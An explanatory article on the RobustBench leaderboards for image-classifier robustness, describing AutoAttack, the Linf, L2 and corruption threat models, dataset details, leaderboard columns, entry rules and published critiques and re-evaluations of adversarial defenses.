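# RobustBench leaderboards: threat models, datasets and entry rules

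## What does a RobustBench score measure?

RobustBench is a public set of leaderboards for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". It ranks them by how often they still give the right answer when a picture is changed slightly, either by an attacker or by ordinary degradation such as noise or fog. Researchers at the University of Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton University started it in 2020. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the design, and Croce and colleagues presented it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

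An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the unprotected network at the bottom of the RobustBench table labels 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. The most durable defense so far is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly.

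Many other defenses seemed robust when published but failed under proper attacks. To measure how common this was, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran one fixed set of attacks on 49 models, most of them from recent conference papers. Robustness was lower than originally reported for 48 of them. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, and the robustness of one defense for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had restarted its attack 180 times.

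Croce and Hein found that even papers trying to follow existing guidelines for testing defenses could evaluate them incorrectly, because no available test worked reliably without adjustment for each new defense. They designed AutoAttack, a set of attacks, to work reliably without that adjustment, and RobustBench grew out of its results table.

### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Let x be a test image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let y be its correct class, and let F(x) be the class to which the model gives its highest score. The threat model fixes what the attacker knows and a set Δ of changes that the attacker may make. On the leaderboards for adversarial attacks the attacker knows the model completely, and Δ contains every change δ up to a maximum size ε, the budget:

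Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

Under the Linf threat model, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under L2, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The Linf budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. A perturbation δ succeeds when it stays within the budget, leaves a valid image, and produces an error:

F(x + δ) ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, meaning F(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ. The permitted perturbations include δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, so an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images that the model classifies correctly.

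A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker may shift all of them at once, so nobody can try every allowed combination. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means no known method solves the problem efficiently in all cases. Exact methods exist, but they do not scale to networks as large as those on the leaderboards.

An attack is a procedure that searches for a successful δ. If it finds one, the image is not robust. If it finds none, either none exists or the search missed it. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack overestimates robust accuracy, and a poorly chosen step size alone can make a fragile model look robust.

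Certification gives a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy. A certified method proves, for a given image, that no permitted change can alter the model's answer, and counting the proven images gives the bound. Croce and colleagues decided against measuring lower bounds because these bounds often fall far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind. Good attacks give upper bounds that are typically much tighter.

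Only one entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 Linf leaderboard has a proven lower bound on robust accuracy as well as an upper bound from attacks. It is a small network trained to be verifiable. Attacks fail on 32.64% of test images and a proof covers 32.24%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a 0.4-point range. The tradeoff is low accuracy on unmodified images, 44.73% against 93.68% for the top entry.

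### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings. The first three are white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients to determine how each pixel value affects the output. The fourth is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs.

The starting point is an older method, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses a loss, a number that grows as the model gets closer to an error. It repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget. Its weakness is the fixed step size. If the size is badly chosen, the loss soon stops rising and further steps achieve little.

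Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the budget, so the attack can search the whole permitted region. At preset checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point it has found. Its only free parameter is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack sets to 100.

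The first of the four attacks is APGD with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. If the model assigns probability p to the correct class, the loss is −log p. Its gradient shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1, and on a computer with finite precision it can become exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. For example, if three classes have raw scores of 10, 6 and 2, the first class gets a probability of about 98%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, so the model is no more robust, but the probability rounds to 1 and the gradient disappears. This is a case of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although the model is not robust.

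The second attack therefore runs APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw scores before their conversion to probabilities. With z_y for the score of the correct class, z_i for the scores of the others, and z₁ and z₃ for the highest and third-highest scores overall, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

In the example above, this gives −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change the result, because the factor cancels. The loss is positive only when the model makes an error. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen wrong class and slightly adjusts the denominator. It repeats the attack for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

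The new loss seems to matter more than the new step rule. Across 43 models trained for Linf robustness, Croce and Hein found that average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% under the most successful fixed-step PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss, even in its untargeted form, lowered the average to 48.53%.

The third attack is the targeted form of FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary). FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision, whereas APGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves toward it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds fits within the budget. FAB uses the gradients of the logits themselves, and it can succeed on some models where gradient masking defeats a loss-based attack.

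Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image, queries the model, and keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to an error. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

Results for three CIFAR-10 defenses show why one attack is not enough. Carmon and colleagues used adversarial training with extra data. Atzmon and colleagues trained a network by controlling the position of its decision boundaries. Xiao and colleagues built a network from "k-winners-take-all" units, which pass on only the largest signals in each layer. The figures, from Croce and Hein, are the percentages of test images still classified correctly after each attack runs alone, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

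| Defense | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first model, the targeted DLR attack alone lowers accuracy almost to the combined figure. On the second, the cross-entropy attack barely lowers accuracy from its clean level, and a researcher who relied on it would have reported a robustness almost twice the real upper bound. On the third, FAB finds no adversarial examples and random search beats every gradient-based method, a pattern that now triggers a warning on the leaderboard. In each row, the combined figure is lower than the lowest single-attack figure because different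 attacks succeed on different images.

RobustBench runs each attack only on the images that the model classified correctly under all the previous ones. One successful perturbation is enough to count an image as a failure, so attacking it again would take time without changing the score. The score is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks.

How much AutoAttack's later attacks add depends on the model. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched AutoAttack's components on and off on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three ordinary robust models, FAB and Square Attack together raised the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, though on one of these models they took more than three quarters of the computation. On a k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack raised the success rate by about 10 points. Melis and colleagues recommend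 the first two attacks for ordinary models and the full sequence where gradient masking is suspected. This is sensible advice for a laboratory testing its own model, but a public leaderboard has less scope to skip attacks because its maintainers cannot know in advance which submissions mask their gradients.

### A worked example

The project's README contains a demonstration by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It uses 50 CIFAR-10 images and the network by Carmon and colleagues from the table above.

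The network classifies 46 of the 50 images correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. APGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of those 46, leaving 27 (54%). APGD with the DLR loss then runs on the remaining 27 and breaks one more, leaving 26 (52%). A plain PGD attack on the same 50 images left 29 (58%), three more than the two APGD attacks together.

The demonstration runs only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and it uses the untargeted DLR loss. Adding FAB and Square Attack could only have lowered the 52% or left it unchanged, yet the same network scores 59.53% on the leaderboard, which uses all four attacks. The difference comes from the small sample. With 50 images, each one is worth two percentage points, and an estimate near 60% has a standard error of about seven points. The official evaluation uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

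### Repeatability and cost

AutoAttack's results can vary between runs because it starts from random points and Square Attack, one of its component attacks, picks patches at random. To measure this variation, Croce and colleagues evaluated four models with four random seeds each.

| Leaderboard | Architecture | Robust accuracy (mean) | Standard deviation, points | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
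| CIFAR-10, Linf | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Linf | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, Linf | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 |

The largest deviation, 0.018 points, corresponds to about two images in 10,000, so the random seed hardly affects a score. This shows only that scores are repeatable. An attack that can't exploit some weakness will miss it with every seed, so four nearly identical results can all be too high by the same amount. Run times depend on the model's size, the dataset and the model's robustness, since the first attack succeeds on most of a fragile model's images and leaves few for the other attacks.

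### Reading the leaderboard

The Linf leaderboard for CIFAR-10 has nine columns. The right-hand column below gives the values for the top entry on RobustBench.

| Column | Meaning | Top entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Position by best known robust accuracy | 1 |
| Method | Title of the paper, with notes on training or evaluation | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* |
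| Standard accuracy | Clean accuracy | 93.68% |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | Share of images that survive all four attacks | 73.71% |
| Best known robust accuracy | Lowest figure from any accepted evaluation | 73.71% |
| AA eval. potentially unreliable | Reliability flag: AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness | No |
| Extra data | Whether training used images from outside the dataset | No |
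| Architecture | Type and size of the network | WideResNet-94-16 |
| Venue | Where and when the paper appeared | ICML 2024 |

The "extra data" column does not count synthetic images, so the top entry is marked "no" even though its developers trained it on 300 million of them. The table ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which can differ from their accuracy under AutoAttack. The second-placed model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than the leader, but a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

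The leaderboards for common corruptions have a single robust accuracy column and no reliability flag, because there is no attacker and so no search that could fail. The score is the plain average of the model's accuracy over images with different types and severities of corruption. It describes typical performance, whereas the Linf and L2 scores describe the worst case anyone has found, so the two kinds of percentage are not comparable. For example, the same ordinary network scores 0% on the CIFAR-10 Linf leaderboard and 73.46% on the CIFAR-10 corruptions leaderboard.

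## Which datasets and perturbations have a leaderboard?

RobustBench has seven leaderboards. Three use CIFAR-10, two use CIFAR-100 and two use ImageNet. CIFAR-100 images are 32×32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10, but are divided into 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Only CIFAR-10 has a leaderboard for L2 perturbations.

| Leaderboard | Budget | Test images | Entries, 2021 | Entries, latest count | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
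|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Linf | 8/255 | 10,000 | 63 | 99 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 18 | 21 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | none | 10,000, in 75 versions each | 15 | 23 | Ensemble of WideResNet-18-2 networks | 96.56% | 92.78% (tied) |
| CIFAR-100, Linf | 8/255 | 10,000 | 14 | 38 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
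| CIFAR-100, corruptions | none | 10,000, in 75 versions each | 4 | 12 | Ensemble of WideResNet-18-2 networks | 79.93% | 71.08% |
| ImageNet, Linf | 4/255 | 5,000 | 6 | 30 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, corruptions | none | 5,000, in 75 versions each | 7 | 12 | DeiT-B | 81.38% | 67.55% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, and the two numbers in its name give its depth and width. Swin-L and DeiT-B are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

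The 2021 counts are from the paper by Croce and colleagues. The latest count for CIFAR-10 Linf is 99 entries on 2 April 2026, including one undefended network. The latest counts for CIFAR-100 Linf and CIFAR-10 corruptions are from the RobustBench pages of 3 April 2026 and 5 August 2025, respectively. The other four rows use the README by Croce and colleagues as of 22 May 2026. It lists only models in the Model Zoo, RobustBench's library of downloadable models, so those leaderboards may have a few more entries.

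None of the tables from April and May 2026 contains a paper from 2025 or 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under Linf. In *VanillaBench*, a July study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust, Bunzel (2026) also found that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

The leaders are only the best of the models that RobustBench has added. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang et al. reported that their very large vision transformer, trained on web-scale data, beat the previous ImageNet Linf record under AutoAttack by 11.4 percentage points, but it is not in the README's ImageNet table. The highest AutoAttack score that Bunzel found on the ImageNet leaderboard was 62.12%, but that model's best known robust accuracy is lower.

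### Comparing the budgets

The Linf and L2 budgets look very different, 8/255 (about 0.031) against 0.5, because they measure different things. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by the full 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

which is about three and a half times the L2 budget. In the other direction, an attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over the image can change each value by

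0.5 / √3072 ≈ 0.009 ≈ 2.3/255

An L2 attacker can also concentrate the budget on fewer values. The attacker can change one value by 0.5, which is half the range from black to white and 16 times the Linf limit, or change 254 values by 8/255 each and leave the other 2,818 unchanged. Each threat model therefore permits some changes that the other forbids, so a defense against one does not necessarily work against the other. Still, the L2 budget of 0.5 seems to be milder in practice, since the leading L2 entry has higher clean and robust accuracy than the leading Linf entry.

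Seven models on the CIFAR-10 Linf leaderboard use a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255), which differs slightly from the official one. RobustBench notes this beside each model.

On ImageNet, the Linf limit is half as large, at 4/255, but the images have many more values. A common input size is 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.1.

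### The ImageNet sample

Both ImageNet leaderboards use the same 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers usually use for testing. The full set has 50,000 images, and running AutoAttack on all of them for every entry would take too long, so Croce and colleagues drew a random sample and published the image numbers.

ImageNet models also differ in how they preprocess images. One may shrink an image to 256 pixels and crop the central 224, while another may use a higher resolution. The attacker changes the preprocessed image, so the number of values to attack depends on the resolution, and attacks are not fully comparable between entries. Croce and colleagues allow any preprocessing and treat it as a design choice, like the architecture. They keep the limit at 4/255 for every resolution because an Linf budget applies to each value separately. A fixed L2 budget would be harder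 to justify because spreading it over more values allows a smaller change to each.

With 5,000 test images, each image accounts for 0.02 percentage points. The top two entries on the ImageNet Linf leaderboard, both Swin-L networks, score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images. Because both models are tested on the same images, the uncertainty in that difference depends on how many images only one of them classifies correctly. A lead of six would reach two standard errors only if there were nine or fewer such images, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks.

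When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet, they found that the same model's clean accuracy varied by up to 0.16 points, or eight images, across different versions of two standard programming libraries. First and second place on the ImageNet leaderboard are therefore best treated as a tie. Croce and colleagues suspected that the versions resize images slightly differently, and they fixed the versions used for the benchmark.

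### How the corruption leaderboards work

The corruption leaderboards use images degraded in advance. There are 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity, so every test image has 75 versions. All 75 count equally in the average. A model that fails completely on one type of corruption but gets everything else right would still score 93.3%. RobustBench also publishes the accuracy for each combination separately, which is more useful to someone who expects, say, fog but not compression.

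The corruptions are public and the same for every entry, so developers can train for them, deliberately or not. One CIFAR-10 entry trained on images with Gaussian noise, and RobustBench notes beside it that the test also includes Gaussian noise. In May 2022 the maintainers added a second set of corruptions for ImageNet, 3D Common Corruptions, partly to see whether models had overfitted to the first. It uses scene geometry to make the effects more realistic. For example, fog can thicken with distance, and blur can depend on which part of the scene is in focus. The set has 12 corruption types at five severities, but the leaderboard still ranks entries by the original 15.

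The maintainers also corrected a mistake in the evaluation code that month. The code had enlarged the ImageNet corruption images, which are already 224×224 pixels, to 256×256 and then cut out the central 224×224, discarding almost a quarter of each picture. When the maintainers removed this step, the first and second entries swapped places.

### Does Linf robustness help against corruptions?

On CIFAR-10, training a model for adversarial robustness usually also makes it more robust to common corruptions. All the entries that RobustBench labels as trained for Linf robustness score between 76.37% and 82.82% on the corruption leaderboard, compared with 73.46% for the undefended network. Training for L2 robustness seems to help more. A model from the same paper as the best Linf-trained entry, with the same architecture but trained for L2 robustness, scores 88.23%.

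The average hides large failures on individual corruptions such as fog. In the README, Croce and colleagues test four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog. The undefended network classifies 74.4% correctly, while the three networks adversarially trained against Linf perturbations classify 38.8%, 31.1% (the network by Carmon and colleagues) and 22.0% correctly. Earlier research attributes this to spatial frequency. Fog mostly alters smooth, large-scale brightness, whereas adversarial training mainly makes a network less sensitive to fine detail.

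On ImageNet, an adversarially trained model can even have lower average accuracy on corrupted images than an undefended one. An Linf-trained WideResNet-50-2 scores 36.09% on the corruption leaderboard, while an undefended ResNet-50 scores 39.48%. Much of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which is 68.64% for the robust model and 76.72% for the undefended one. Each model keeps a little over half of its clean accuracy under corruption, so adversarial training did not make this network more fragile to corruptions, but it gave too little protection to offset the loss in clean accuracy.

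### Are small perturbations the right test?

The most common objection to Linf and L2 budgets is that real attackers do not have to stay within them. Someone trying to fool a camera can put a sticker on an object, rotate the object, or change the lighting. Each of these can change some pixel values by far more than 8/255 without confusing a person.

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real deployment. They still consider it worth testing because the threat model is realistic where an attacker can submit an image file directly, without going through a camera. They add that robust models have proved useful outside security, for example as a starting point for training on other tasks and for making a network's decisions easier to interpret. In 2021 they named sparse changes, adversarial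 patches and adversarially chosen corruptions as candidates for new leaderboards. As of May 2026, the README still listed only Linf, L2 and common corruptions.

Recent evidence supports the "not sufficient" part, that a model can withstand AutoAttack's small changes and still draw the line between two classes in a different place from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked sixty people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%. The design forces this average to 50%, because a person must side with exactly one of the two models that disagree. The more informative result comes from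 17 other RobustBench models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures are deliberately difficult, so the gap between models and people is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

### Is 8/255 too large?

Another objection is that the CIFAR-10 budget lets the attacker change the image too much. The usual justification for a budget is that any change within it leaves the content of the picture the same. If a change does alter the content, the benchmark penalizes models for giving a sensible answer.

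In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacked images still show their original label, using their own model, which leads the CIFAR-10 Linf leaderboard. AutoAttack produced 2,629 test images that the model misclassified. Three people and GPT-4 labeled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Most of the human judges made the same mistake as the model on 39% of the invalid images, and the rest showed no clear object.

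Assuming people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the leading model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. This suggests that 100% is not a reasonable target, and that the model's 73.71% is closer to human performance than its distance from 100% implies. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49%.

The study also measured how robustness grows with model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. The resulting formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% no matter how much computing power developers use. Reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time.

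The human figures are rough. All three judges were members of the research team, and the images were generated with AutoAttack to fool the model, not people. Some of the images were also hard to begin with, since the judges made mistakes on the unmodified versions too. The corrected score of 79.49% is a limited basis for ranking because the researchers removed only images that this model had failed, so its score could only go up. An attack on another model would produce different images, which someone would also have to judge. The exact numbers are less certain than the general finding that, at 8/255, an attack on a strongly robust model sometimes changes what the picture shows.

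Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, called the same budget unrealistically strong for another reason: the attacked images are easy to detect. They attacked an undefended WideResNet-28-10 and trained a simple detector to recognize the attacked images. The detector uses the Fourier transform to describe each image as a sum of regular patterns, from coarse to fine, and passes the strengths of these patterns to a standard classifier.

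On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network every time, but the best version of the image-only detector caught every attack. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two older attacks that look for the smallest successful change, also fooled the network every time, but the detector missed 53% and 43% of their images, respectively. Lowering AutoAttack's budget did not make it competitive with these attacks. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack would rarely succeed against a system with even a basic detector.

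This point is fair for undefended networks but weaker as a criticism of the leaderboard. AutoAttack's changes don't need to be hard to detect, because RobustBench's rules count any change within the budget equally. The experiment also didn't test attacks designed to evade the detector, which an attacker who knew about it would use. The tiny changes that DeepFool finds on an undefended model would mostly be too small to fool a robust one. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the reported scores imply that the detector that caught every AutoAttack image also rejected about 8% of the clean ones.

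Lorenz and colleagues also argued that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32×32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, compared with 4.33% at 64×64 and 0.67% at 128×128. The attack therefore becomes easier to detect as resolution rises, but this does not test whether a defense that does well on CIFAR-10 also does well on ImageNet. That would require comparing the same training methods on both datasets, and the leaderboards allow only a loose comparison because their entries also differ in architecture and training data.

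### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench reports each model's clean accuracy but gives little indication of what it would be without a defense. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 models on the four Linf and L2 leaderboards. The baselines are the best undefended model for the dataset and an undefended model of the same architecture. The last two columns cover the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for the matching architecture.

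| Leaderboard | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended model, points | Gap to same architecture, points | Models with a direct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Linf | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.92 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −4.04 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, Linf | 66.61% | −29.47 | −13.96 | 10 |
| ImageNet, Linf | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | 30 |

The gap to the best undefended model measures how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model. It overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the best undefended models are often larger and some were trained on enormous additional datasets. The gap between models with the same architecture isolates that loss better, although it is based on few models for two of the leaderboards.

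The ImageNet row appears to include an undefended ResNet-50 with 0% robust accuracy. The row's mean clean accuracy of 73.12% matches the mean of all 30 entries in the README, which include that model. Leaving it out would make the ImageNet gaps slightly larger.

The choice of undefended model for comparison matters most at the top of the table. The leading CIFAR-10 Linf model has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, which is 1.1 points below the undefended network on the same leaderboard and 5.8 points below Bunzel's best undefended model, at 99.50%. The L2 leader's clean accuracy of 95.54% is higher than the 94.78% of the undefended network on its leaderboard, but about four points below Bunzel's best undefended model.

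## Which defenses may enter, and how have the entry rules changed?

RobustBench accepts a classifier only if it meets three conditions. Its gradients with respect to the input must generally be non-zero. Its forward pass, the computation from image to answer, must be fully deterministic and contain no optimization loop.

The conditions exist because AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy is useful only if its attacks work. Croce and colleagues noticed that many failed defenses had stopped the standard attacks in similar ways, without making the model much more robust. Evaluating each of these defenses requires an attack designed for it alone, which takes time and makes scores hard to compare. The researchers therefore chose to rank fewer defenses so that the ranking would be more reliable.

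### Non-zero gradients

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A pixel at 0.24 becomes 0.2. If an attacker raises it to 0.241, it still becomes 0.2 and the model's output stays the same, so the gradient for that pixel is zero. With q for the rounding and L for the loss of the classifier behind it, the chain rule gives

∇ₓ L(q(x)) = q′(x) · ∇L(q(x)) = 0

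for almost every x. PGD and APGD follow the gradient, so they stay where they started. The model is still vulnerable, though. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the attacker can raise the pixel from 0.24 to 0.27, which rounds to 0.3. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the budget.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around the problem. The attacker runs the real defense, including the rounding, to get the model's output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A common stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Then q′(x) counts as 1, and the attack uses

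∇ₓ L(q(x)) ≈ ∇L(q(x))

This is wrong for any single pixel but often good enough to show the attack which way to go.

Croce and colleagues consider BPDA hard to standardize because someone has to find the component that blocks the gradient and choose a substitute for it, and a substitute that suits one defense may not suit another. The identity function works for rounding, which barely changes the image, but not for a component that changes the image heavily. Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack are the alternative, but they are generally weaker. The organizers also knew of no competitive defense that relied only on zero gradients, so the rule excluded little of value.

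The rule applies to the classifier's own outputs, not to one particular loss. Vanishing cross-entropy gradients, as in the network by Atzmon and colleagues, do not require a special attack because the DLR loss avoids them. Even with cross-entropy, Croce and Hein estimated that network's robustness much more accurately just by dividing its raw scores by a constant.

A defense that meets the rule can still mask its gradients. A small trainable network placed in front of a classifier can do this even when every component is differentiable. Against such models, 50-step PGD with five restarts lowers accuracy by only a few percent, while a variant of BPDA succeeds almost every time.

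### A deterministic forward pass

Some defenses add random noise to the image, transform it at random, or choose at random between several networks, so the same image can get different answers. Robust accuracy then has no obvious definition. Suppose a model labels an attacked image correctly in 60% of runs. A single test would probably count the image as robust. An attacker who can submit it ten times will almost certainly see an error, because the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A leaderboard would have to decide how many attempts to allow.

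Randomness also makes gradients noisy. A gradient from one run reflects the random choices in that run and may mislead the attack on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over N runs:

g = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ L(x; rᵢ)

Here rᵢ stands for the random choices in run i. The average is more stable, but each step costs N times as much.

Croce and Hein tested randomized defenses separately when they introduced AutoAttack. They averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and let Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo its result. In all nine tests, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and in seven the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. Yang and colleagues had reported 52.8% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10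 defense that combines random preprocessing with adversarial training, but Croce and Hein measured 26.3%.

Gradient-free attacks were a poor fallback. On a randomized ensemble by Wang and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 82.39%, Square Attack alone left 78.61% of images correctly classified, while APGD with cross-entropy, which uses gradients, left 48.81%.

Croce and Hein concluded from these tests that AutoAttack was suitable for randomized defenses, yet RobustBench excluded such defenses later the same year. The tests showed that the original evaluations were too weak, but not that the new figures were close to the true values. Croce and colleagues later pointed to defenses for which EoT had not been sufficient.

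Another weakness is that AutoAttack judges each image by a single run, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the attack's code. If a randomized model misclassifies an image by chance, AutoAttack counts the attack as successful and stops attacking that image, although the model may classify it correctly next time.

Many defenses that transform images at random add too little randomness to stop even an ordinary gradient attack. Any protection they give comes from the classifier being less consistent on transformed images, so training it to handle the transformations better tends to weaken the defense.

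Defenses that combine randomness with gradient masking are especially hard to evaluate with a fixed test. Square Attack can break a single model that masks its gradients, but it fails against a simple randomized ensemble of such models. Such ensembles have achieved AutoAttack scores close to the record, even though BPDA almost always breaks this type of gradient masking. If RobustBench had accepted randomized models, one of these ensembles could have ranked near the top.

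### No optimization loop

An ordinary network applies the same fixed operations to every image. A test-time adaptive defense instead solves a small optimization problem for each image before answering. Some of these defenses "purify" the image, while others adjust the network's parameters or internal signals. A purifying defense might use a function g that measures how suspicious an image looks, and search for a small correction c that makes it look less so:

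c* = argmin g(x + c), answer = F(x + c*)

The correction depends on the image, so computing an exact gradient requires differentiating through every step of the search. With dozens of steps, this takes a lot of computation, and the gradient can vanish or explode. Some steps may not be differentiable.

One way around this is a hand-crafted loss that targets the classifier and the inner search together, such as

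L(x) − λ · g(x)

An image that maximizes this objective fools the classifier and also passes as clean in the purifier, which therefore does little to correct it. The attacker has to choose the terms and the weight λ for each defense, and a bad choice makes the defense look stronger than it is. Hwang and colleagues, who proposed a purifier of this type, tried such an attack on their defense and found it no more effective than attacking the classifier alone. A different attack later reduced the defense's robust accuracy from a reported 52.65% to 43.8%, below the 49.3% of the same classifier without purification.

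That result is from Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They tested nine defenses on CIFAR-10, eight with the usual Linf budget of 8/255 and one with 2/255. The attacker knew everything about each defense except the state of its random number generator. For each defense, the researchers compared the reported robust accuracy with the robust accuracy they measured and with that of the static model, meaning the underlying classifier without test-time optimization.

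Four of the nine show the range of outcomes. Shi and colleagues adjust an image until altered copies of it get similar scores. Yoon and colleagues add noise to the image, then remove it with a generative model. Alfarra and colleagues change the image to raise the classifier's confidence in its first answer. Mao and colleagues use a separate network to compare altered copies of the image with each other and with other images, then correct the image based on that comparison.

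| Defense | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested | Static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

Shi and colleagues had attacked the static model with a one-step method and passed the resulting images to the full defense. Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead attacked the full defense using BPDA. They averaged the gradients over the purifier's intermediate images to push all of them toward an error, and the defense classified almost none of the attacked images correctly.

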